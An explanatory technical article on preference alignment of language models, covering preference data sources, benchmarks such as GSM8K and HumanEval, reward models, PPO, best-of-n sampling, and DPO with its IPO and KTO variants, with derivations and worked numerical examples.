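# Preference alignment of large language models: methods, and effects on question answering, mathematics and code

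## What preference alignment is and how its effects are measured

Preference alignment trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. People or other AI models can supply these judgements. For maths problems and programs, software can often supply them by checking which answer is correct. Developers do this training after the model has learned language from a huge body of text, mostly to make its answers more helpful, safer or more accurate. The measured improvement depends heavily on where the judgements came from, and also on which earlier model is used as the baseline.

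### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model first goes through pretraining. Developers cut web pages, books and articles into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model until it predicts each next token well. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual amount of text at one to twenty trillion tokens. The goal is to make this sum as small as possible:

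L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(next token | tokens before it)

Here θ is the model's parameters and p_θ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The sum runs over every position in every document, and the formula has no term for a question, a user or a correct answer.

A pretrained model continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model given further training by the Allen Institute for AI, replied to the same words with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Both outputs name the president, but only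 Tülu's is much use as an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer trains the model to imitate good replies to example prompts, using the same next-token objective as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Its SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts, and hired labelers wrote the replies. The scale has grown since. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model that was trained on nine million SFT examples, all from public datasets. Other language models wrote many of the replies.

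Imitation has limits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, noted that the imitation objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model to copy weak examples as well as good ones. Imitation also requires people to produce examples, which they cannot do for some tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach simulated robots behavior that people can recognize but not demonstrate, such as a backflip. They had people watch pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. They also found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than score one.

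This advantage probably shrinks as answers get longer and more technical. Almost anyone can pick the better of two backflips, but picking the valid one of two forty-line proofs may take nearly as much work as writing a proof.

### Preference pairs and where the labels come from

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The three examples below are invented.

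| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Which planet has the shortest year? | Mercury. It goes round the Sun in about 88 days. | Venus, because it is the hottest planet. |
| Pens cost £2 for three. What do 12 pens cost? | Twelve pens make four groups of three, so they cost 4 × £2 = £8. | 12 × £2 = £24. |
| Write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. | `def largest(xs): return max(xs)` | `def largest(xs): return xs[-1]` |

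A preference pair records only which of two answers was preferred. The label is the same whether the rejected answer was slightly clumsy or dangerously wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a weakness of pairwise comparisons in general.

A person could label all three rows. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors through a screening test and had them rank answers to about 33,000 prompts. They say the result reflects the preferences of one specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers themselves, rather than "human values" in general. People also disagree with each other. In Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries, trained labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Another careful person would therefore have given a different label in roughly a quarter of cases.

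An AI judge, a language model that reads both answers and picks one, could also label all three rows. It is far cheaper than a contractor, but its labels may reflect its own biases. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the Allen Institute built the preference data for its open model OLMo 3. For part of the data, GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from the answers of a pool of 23 open models. For another 125,000 pairs, the developers took one answer from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, and marked the larger model's answer as chosen without comparing the two.

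A program can check the pens answer by comparing the final number with 8, and the Python function by running it. A pair labelled this way, without relying on opinion, is a correctness pair. The developers of Mellum 2, a language model released in 2026, used only such checks for its reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt allowed one, so they didn't need a reward model (a model that learns from preference pairs to give any answer a score), whose noise might have obscured the training signal. Relying on checks narrows the range of tasks, and a poorly designed check can accept a wrong answer. The rejected function in the table returns the last item of the list, so it would pass if the only test were the list 1, 2, 3.

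The names of the methods don't reliably show where the labels come from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward model, usually with a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting far from its starting point. In the classic version, people label the pairs used to train the reward model. But Chang and colleagues use "RLHF" for a stage with no new human labels. They took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, without using its human labels, and scored the outputs of the policy (the model being trained) with an existing open reward model. Any human judgement in that stage comes from the data used to train the reward model. Even the 2017 paper on "human preferences" included runs in which a program labelled the pairs by looking up which clip had earned the higher true reward. Much of what the literature calls human feedback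 is AI feedback or an automatic check, so readers have to check the methods section to find the source of the labels.

### How the field got here

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of agents' behavior to train the agents in Atari games and simulated robotics, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model ten times its size. Developers applied the method to assistants in 2022, with InstructGPT, Anthropic's early work on Claude and, in November, ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained with InstructGPT's methods. In 2023 direct preference optimization (DPO) removed the need for a separate reward model. In late 2024 Tülu 3 introduced the term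 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which the reward comes from an automatic check, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the approach widely known a few months later.

By 2026, preference training is one stage among several. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 both use SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) describes DPO as learning taste from a learned judge and RLVR as learning judgement from a program. Chang and colleagues at Amazon put reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding right after SFT, with automatic verifiers as the reward. Instruction following and three stages of tool use come next. RLHF comes last to limit the model's exposure to a learned reward, which is the easiest kind to game.

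The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists 1,864 reinforcement learning steps for that model. Of these, 1,480 went to mathematics, puzzles and code, almost entirely with checked rewards, and the other 384 went to chat, style and instruction following. In open recipes like this one, much of the training in mathematics and code uses checked rewards, and the rest relies mostly on opinions about answers. The companies with the strongest models publish much less about their recipes.

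### What the tests score

Eight tests come up again and again in studies of preference alignment.

| Test | Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | Four-option questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | The right letter; guessing gets 25% |
| TruthfulQA (2021) | 817 questions that invite a popular misconception | A true answer, either free text that a person or model grades, or multiple choice |
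| SQuAD (2016) | Questions about a Wikipedia passage; the 2018 version adds some with no answer | The same words as the reference answer, with part credit for overlap |
| DROP (2019) | Questions about a passage that call for counting, adding or sorting | As for SQuAD |
| GSM8K (2021) | School word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set | The right final number |
| MATH (2021) | Competition problems, 5,000 in the test set; MATH-500 is a subset | The right final answer |
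| HumanEval (2021) | 164 Python functions to write from a description | Code that passes every unit test |
| MBPP (2021) | 974 short Python exercises | Code that passes its tests, usually three |

None of the mathematics or code tests assesses the model's reasoning, so a correct number gets full marks even when the reasoning behind it is faulty.

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single try is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. To estimate it for one problem, researchers draw n answers (n at least k), count the c correct ones and compute

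pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that a random batch of k answers contains no correct one. With ten answers of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The test score is the average over all problems.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving each problem in a test, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of 99.9% and the second has a pass@10 of 50%. So a rise in pass@1 may mean that a model can solve new problems, or only that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes.

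Most of these tests no longer separate the leading models. Systems passed the human score on SQuAD by 2019, and in June 2024 Anthropic reported 96.4% on GSM8K and 92.0% on HumanEval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 90.8% on MMLU, only 7.1 and 2.3 points above DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without R1's reasoning training. The gap was 40.6 points on AIME 2024, a much harder competition exam. Chang and colleagues don't report any of the eight tests in their main comparison of 2026.

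Studies of small models still use these benchmarks because a model with a few billion parameters often scores near the middle of the scale, leaving room for its score to rise or fall. Scoring also takes few resources and is mostly automatic, and years of earlier results are available for comparison. However, the scores are noisy. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so for a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is about 4 points, and a 3-point gain (five problems) could easily be due to chance. The corresponding standard errors are about 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MMLU. Verma found that a ranking from a 36-question evaluation changed when the evaluation grew to 500 questions.

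Old test questions also leak into training data. Chang and colleagues screened their SFT examples for mathematics and science test questions and confirmed 68 matches, most of them exact or near-exact copies of AIME 2024 problems.

### Baselines and win rates

Studies of preference alignment measure gains over different starting points, which may be a raw pretrained model, an SFT model or an instruction-tuned release that has already been through preference training. Raw pretrained models are the easiest to improve on, because part of any gain over them is just learning to stop after the answer.

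The choice of baseline can determine whether a training stage appears to help or hurt. Amazon's model and GLM-4.5-Air, the base model vendor's instruction-tuned release, both start from the same pretrained model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the score of Chang and colleagues' SFT model by 5.3 points, from 68.2 to 73.5, but left it 0.4 points below GLM-4.5-Air. On AIME 2025, the same stage lowered the score from 90.8 to 88.0, but the result was above GLM-4.5-Air's 84.2.

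Published tables don't always make clear which baseline a gain is measured from. Liu and colleagues report that R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning alone, gained 31.8 points on AIME 2024 over the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2. But R1-Zero was trained from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, which scored 15.6 according to DeepSeek, so its gain over that model was about 55 points.

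Many studies of preference alignment report a win rate instead of accuracy. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or an AI, prefers one model's answer to another's. It depends on what the model is compared with. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples, the figure fell to 71%.

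Win rates also depend on taste. Stiennon and colleagues found that length accounted for about a third of the gap between their larger feedback-trained model and its SFT counterpart, because the feedback-trained model wrote longer summaries. A higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers either, since one of two models can win even when both get a sum wrong. In the final RLHF stage at Amazon, the win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test with an AI judge, rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, while accuracy on AIME 2025 was 90.0% both before and after.

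## Reward models and reinforcement learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a number to push up, and classic RLHF gets it from a reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to pretrained language models at OpenAI, and Ouyang and colleagues later used this version of it for InstructGPT:

1. Supervised fine-tuning produces a model that answers prompts passably.
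2. This model writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and the developers train a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

Asking people for comparisons instead of scores costs little. On synthetic tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful.

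### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who presented it in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work the same way on a different scale, where a lead of 1 is about 174 points.

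The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer, which outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Its loss on one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. If the reward model puts the chosen answer ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, so the pairs that the reward model ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on it.

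The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Developers therefore choose a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the answers written by their labelers averaged 0.

Those labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. It also took less compute because the reward model processed each answer only once.

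The resulting reward models correctly predicted about 72% of choices by the labelers whose data they were trained on and about 70% of choices by other labelers. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choice roughly as well as another labeler would. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

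### What a single score cannot express

Suppose 60% of labelers always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The Bradley–Terry model then assigns the short answer a reward 0.41 higher than the long one. It would assign the same difference if every labeler were nearly indifferent and picked the short answer 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning on this reward favors short answers for everyone, including the 40% who prefer long ones.

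*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that no number of pairwise choices can reveal the different types of labeler behind them, and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at least four answers at a time, but the reward model's loss splits each ranking into pairs.

Preferences can also be cyclic. People might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is shorter. No scores can satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. If the three preferences are equally strong, a Bradley–Terry model can do no better than give all three answers the same score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found that Bradley–Terry reward models predicted cyclic preferences no better than guessing. Their alternative, which represents each answer with a list of numbers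 instead of a single score, was almost always right.

It is less clear how much cycles matter in ordinary preference data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, added a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry score. This improved results with Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out better answers. This small gain suggests that cycles cause only a minor share of a reward model's errors, at least on that test. Correctness pairs can't form cycles, because each ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

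### The objective and its optimum

Once the reward model is ready, the developers train the policy π to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model that training started from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical.

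Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at 10 for one task, continuing stories in a cheerful tone. At that value, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Because the continuations were 24 tokens long, this is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind the reward model learned to score. In the story task, the labelers judged only tone, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even with a perfect reward model.

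The best policy under the full objective has a simple formula. For one prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now define a new policy

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

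r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π_opt)

Z doesn't depend on π, so training can change only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The unique best policy is therefore π_opt, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

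*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this derivation line by line. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula using calculus and notes that the formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) bases the method of the same name on the formula rearranged to give r.

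### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference model gives only three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.60, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. They add up to 2.15, and dividing each by this total gives the fourth column. The average reward is 0.50 for the reference model, 1.06 at the optimum with β = 1, and 1.59 with β = 0.5.

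Always giving answer C would earn a reward of 2, but with β = 1 the penalty would be log(1/0.1) = 2.30, for a net score of −0.30. That is worse than not training at all, which scores 0.50. The optimum scores 0.77.

Training of this kind reweights answers the model could already give. A fourth answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero however high its reward. If its reference probability were one in a million and its reward were 5, training would raise its probability to only 0.007% with β = 1 and 0.27% with β = 0.5. Korbak and colleagues describe the process as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

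This doesn't put a hard limit on what training can teach. Language models give every possible text at least a tiny probability, and with β = 0.1 the one-in-a-million answer would get nearly all the probability. But in practice the policy learns from answers it samples, and it would almost never sample that one. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one problem can make good answers to another more likely.

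Ziegler and colleagues checked how close training gets to the optimum, using a small model and an automatic measure of positive tone as the reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million training samples, the policy was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only for fairly small KL divergences, because larger ones would have required too many samples.

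### One PPO update

Developers can't compute π_opt directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Classic RLHF instead moves the model towards π_opt in small steps, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games.

To begin an update, the current policy generates an answer to each prompt in a batch (512 answers in Ziegler and colleagues' summarization runs), and the software stores the probability of every token as π_old. The reward model then gives each complete answer one score, while the KL penalty is applied token by token.

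The next step is to work out whether an answer did better than expected. A second network, the value model, reads the answer up to a given token and predicts the reward still to come. In its simplest form, the advantage of token t is

A_t = reward received from token t onwards − V(text before token t)

If the value model predicted a reward of 0.5 and the answer received 1.2, the advantage is +0.7, and the update should make that token more likely. Many implementations also blend in the value model's later predictions, which makes the estimate less noisy.

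The update itself compares the new probability of each token with the old one, using the ratio ρ_t = π(token t) / π_old(token t). PPO maximizes the average over all tokens of

min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)

Here clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. For a token with an old probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +0.7, raising the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. With a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops improving the objective at 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the next step can still correct it.

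Clipping lets developers reuse a batch several times before they sample a new one. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch. Developers also train the value model to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards the answers received. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

Schulman and colleagues measured the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without clipping or any other limit on the size of updates, it averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy. The networks were tiny, so these numbers don't carry over to language models, but they show how much oversized updates can harm training.

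Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model.

The procedure requires a lot of compute. It uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward model and value model the same size, and kept the value model separate so that its early updates wouldn't damage the policy. Reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

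### One score for a long answer

In classic RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished answer. This works reasonably well for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, which were under 48 tokens. A proof or a program can run to thousands of tokens, and one score doesn't show which tokens were responsible for the result.

If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of its proofs will be fully correct. A failed proof will still have more than 18 correct steps on average. If the whole proof gets a low score, the update makes the correct steps less likely along with the wrong ones. The same thing happens to a program that fails its tests because of one wrong index.

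Good steps appear more often in successful proofs than in failed ones, so these errors average out, but only over many samples. A good value model can help by lowering its prediction right after a mistake, so that the penalty falls mainly on that step. But it has to learn to detect mistakes from the same end-of-answer scores, which is hard when the proofs are long and varied.

A pass-or-fail score also provides little training signal on hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a set of 16 answers will include a correct one only 1.6% of the time. Otherwise, all 16 get the same score, and only the KL penalty can update the policy. Developers have tried scoring individual steps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the value model with a comparison between answers to the same prompt.

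### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. The reference model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

With the three answers above and n = 4, the user gets C if at least one of the four samples is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. The user gets A only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.6⁴ = 0.13. The probability of B is the remaining 0.53. C is about as likely as at the optimum with β = 1, but A is much less likely. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same if C's reward were 20 instead of 2.

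Best-of-n sampling needs no training, so it is a convenient way to test a scoring rule. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. As they increased n, the number of candidate summaries, the quality of the summaries picked by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a lower level than that of the summaries picked by the reward models.

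The drawback of best-of-n sampling is that it must generate n answers to every question, whereas PPO does most of its computation once, during training. It is also impractical for moving far from the reference model's output distribution. Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence from the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is close to exact when the model rarely repeats an answer. It is 1.8 for n = 16. Matching the KL divergence of 10 in Ziegler and colleagues' story task would take about 60,000 answers per prompt.

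For mathematics and code, the value of best-of-n depends on the scorer. With a perfect checker, it solves a problem whenever at least one of the n answers is correct, so its accuracy equals pass@n. A reward model that sometimes scores a wrong answer above a correct one will do worse, and a larger n makes it more likely that the sample includes an answer it scores too highly.

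## Direct preference optimization and its variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no sampling during training. It uses two models, the policy and a frozen reference model, while classic RLHF also uses a reward model and a value model.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the previous section's formula for the best policy, solved for the reward:

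r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. For two answers to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

This gives the probability of a preference in terms of two language models, with no reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* puts the policy being trained, π, in the place of π_opt and adjusts it until it predicts the labels as well as possible. Let Δ be the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, so that Δ_w = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) for the chosen answer, and Δ_l is the same quantity for the rejected one. The loss on one pair is then

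loss = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l))

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with βΔ as the reward. The difference β(Δ_w − Δ_l) is the margin.

This form of the reward can represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry model can express. Adding a suitable constant for each prompt puts any reward function in this form, and these constants change neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

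The derivation assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the dataset, but developers often use public datasets whose answers came from other models. In that case, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers, to bring the reference model closer to the data.

### The gradient and the weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

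−β · σ(−margin) · (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x))

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−margin) weights each pair. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −1, the weight is 0.73.

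As in reward model training, the pairs with the most influence are those that the policy's implicit reward ranks opposite to their labels. Mislabelled pairs therefore keep a high weight for as long as the implicit reward ranks them correctly. The weights are still necessary, since the language model degenerated in the DPO experiments when it was trained without them.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

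Suppose β = 0.1, and training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 12. The margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1.0, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, but the chosen answer is now e⁻² = 0.14 times as likely as before. Raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowering the rejected answer's by 8 would give the same loss but make the chosen answer 7.4 times as likely as before.

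If both answers started with a probability of 0.10, they now have probabilities of 0.014 and almost zero. The other 0.186 of probability has moved to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not control which ones.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls while the chosen answers become less likely on average. This is harmless if the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one. To find out when it does harm, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

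A language model chooses its next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for each token. In their explanation, a DPO step moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. With "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes much of what the two tokens share, including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction can favor "Yes".

For longer answers, "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" uses the model's internal states to score how similar the chosen and rejected answers are. The experiments ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI judgements. Chosen answers became much less likely after training on the most similar pairs and more likely after training on the least similar ones. Edit distance between the two answers, which earlier research had suggested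 as the cause, didn't predict the effect.

The logarithms in the loss add to the problem, because a log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. If the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.10, its log-probability can rise by at most 2.3. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities to widen by 10, so most of the change has to come from the rejected answer. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero minimizes the loss almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers. The chosen answers first became more likely. As the rejected answers' probabilities approached zero, the chosen answers became less likely too, and two answers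 that appeared in no training pair became more likely.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also occurs on held-out test pairs, where both chosen and rejected answers became much less likely.

This often does little damage in ordinary conversation, because a good answer has many good paraphrases that can take up the lost probability. It does more damage in mathematics and code, where one wrong digit or index can make the whole answer wrong. For example, two solutions to the pens problem might be identical until one ends in "£8" and the other in "£6". The tokens "8" and "6" are similar, so training could make both less likely and "7" more likely. Developers also get such pairs when they sample several solutions from one model and check the final answers. For this reason, iterative reasoning preference optimization, a DPO method for mathematics, adds an imitation term to the loss.

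The same problem can affect safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of a very similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

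### IPO: a target for the margin

Most datasets label each pair only once, so the chosen answer wins 100% of the recorded comparisons. If the label comes from checking which answer is correct, repeating the check would give the same result every time. A Bradley–Terry model can fit a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as this difference grows, and the policy can drift far from the reference model whatever the value of β.

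Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the difference a finite target:

loss = (Δ_w − Δ_l − 1/(2τ))²

Here τ is the strength of the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), written by several of IPO's inventors, explains that IPO drops the Bradley–Terry reward and directly maximizes the probability that the policy's answer beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus τ times the KL divergence.

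With τ = 0.1, the target difference is 5. In the example above, the difference is 10, so the IPO loss is 25, the same as before training. IPO would have stopped increasing the difference around the target.

But IPO doesn't prevent displacement. With τ = 0.1, the IPO loss would be zero if the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected one's by 7, and the chosen answer would again be only 0.14 times as likely as before. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO both control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, but neither keeps each probability close to its reference value. IPO can also leave the ranking wrong. A result in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) implies that, at the same τ, if the reference model assigns the rejected answer more than e⁵ ≈ 148 times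 the probability of the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss will still assign the rejected answer a higher probability.

### KTO: one answer at a time

DPO and IPO need two answers to each prompt. Many products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data and named it Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it:

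loss = λ_D · (1 − σ(β(Δ − z₀))) for a good answer

loss = λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − Δ))) for a bad answer

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If training makes good answers more likely only through crude changes that affect all outputs, z₀ also rises and cancels the gain. Sampling new answers to estimate z₀ would be slow, so the software pairs each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the batch and averages Δ over these mismatched pairs. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between good and bad answers. With ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D to between 10 and 15 times λ_U.

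In the running example, with z₀ = 0 and both weights at 1, KTO's loss on the rejected answer falls from 0.50 to 0.23, but its loss on the chosen answer rises from 0.50 to 0.55. KTO penalizes the drop in the chosen answer's probability, although the total loss still falls.

KTO also treats outliers differently. Its gradient shrinks towards zero for any answer whose Δ is far from z₀ in either direction, so a good answer that has become very unlikely has little influence on training. This protects the model from wrong labels, but may prevent it from learning from hard examples it needs.

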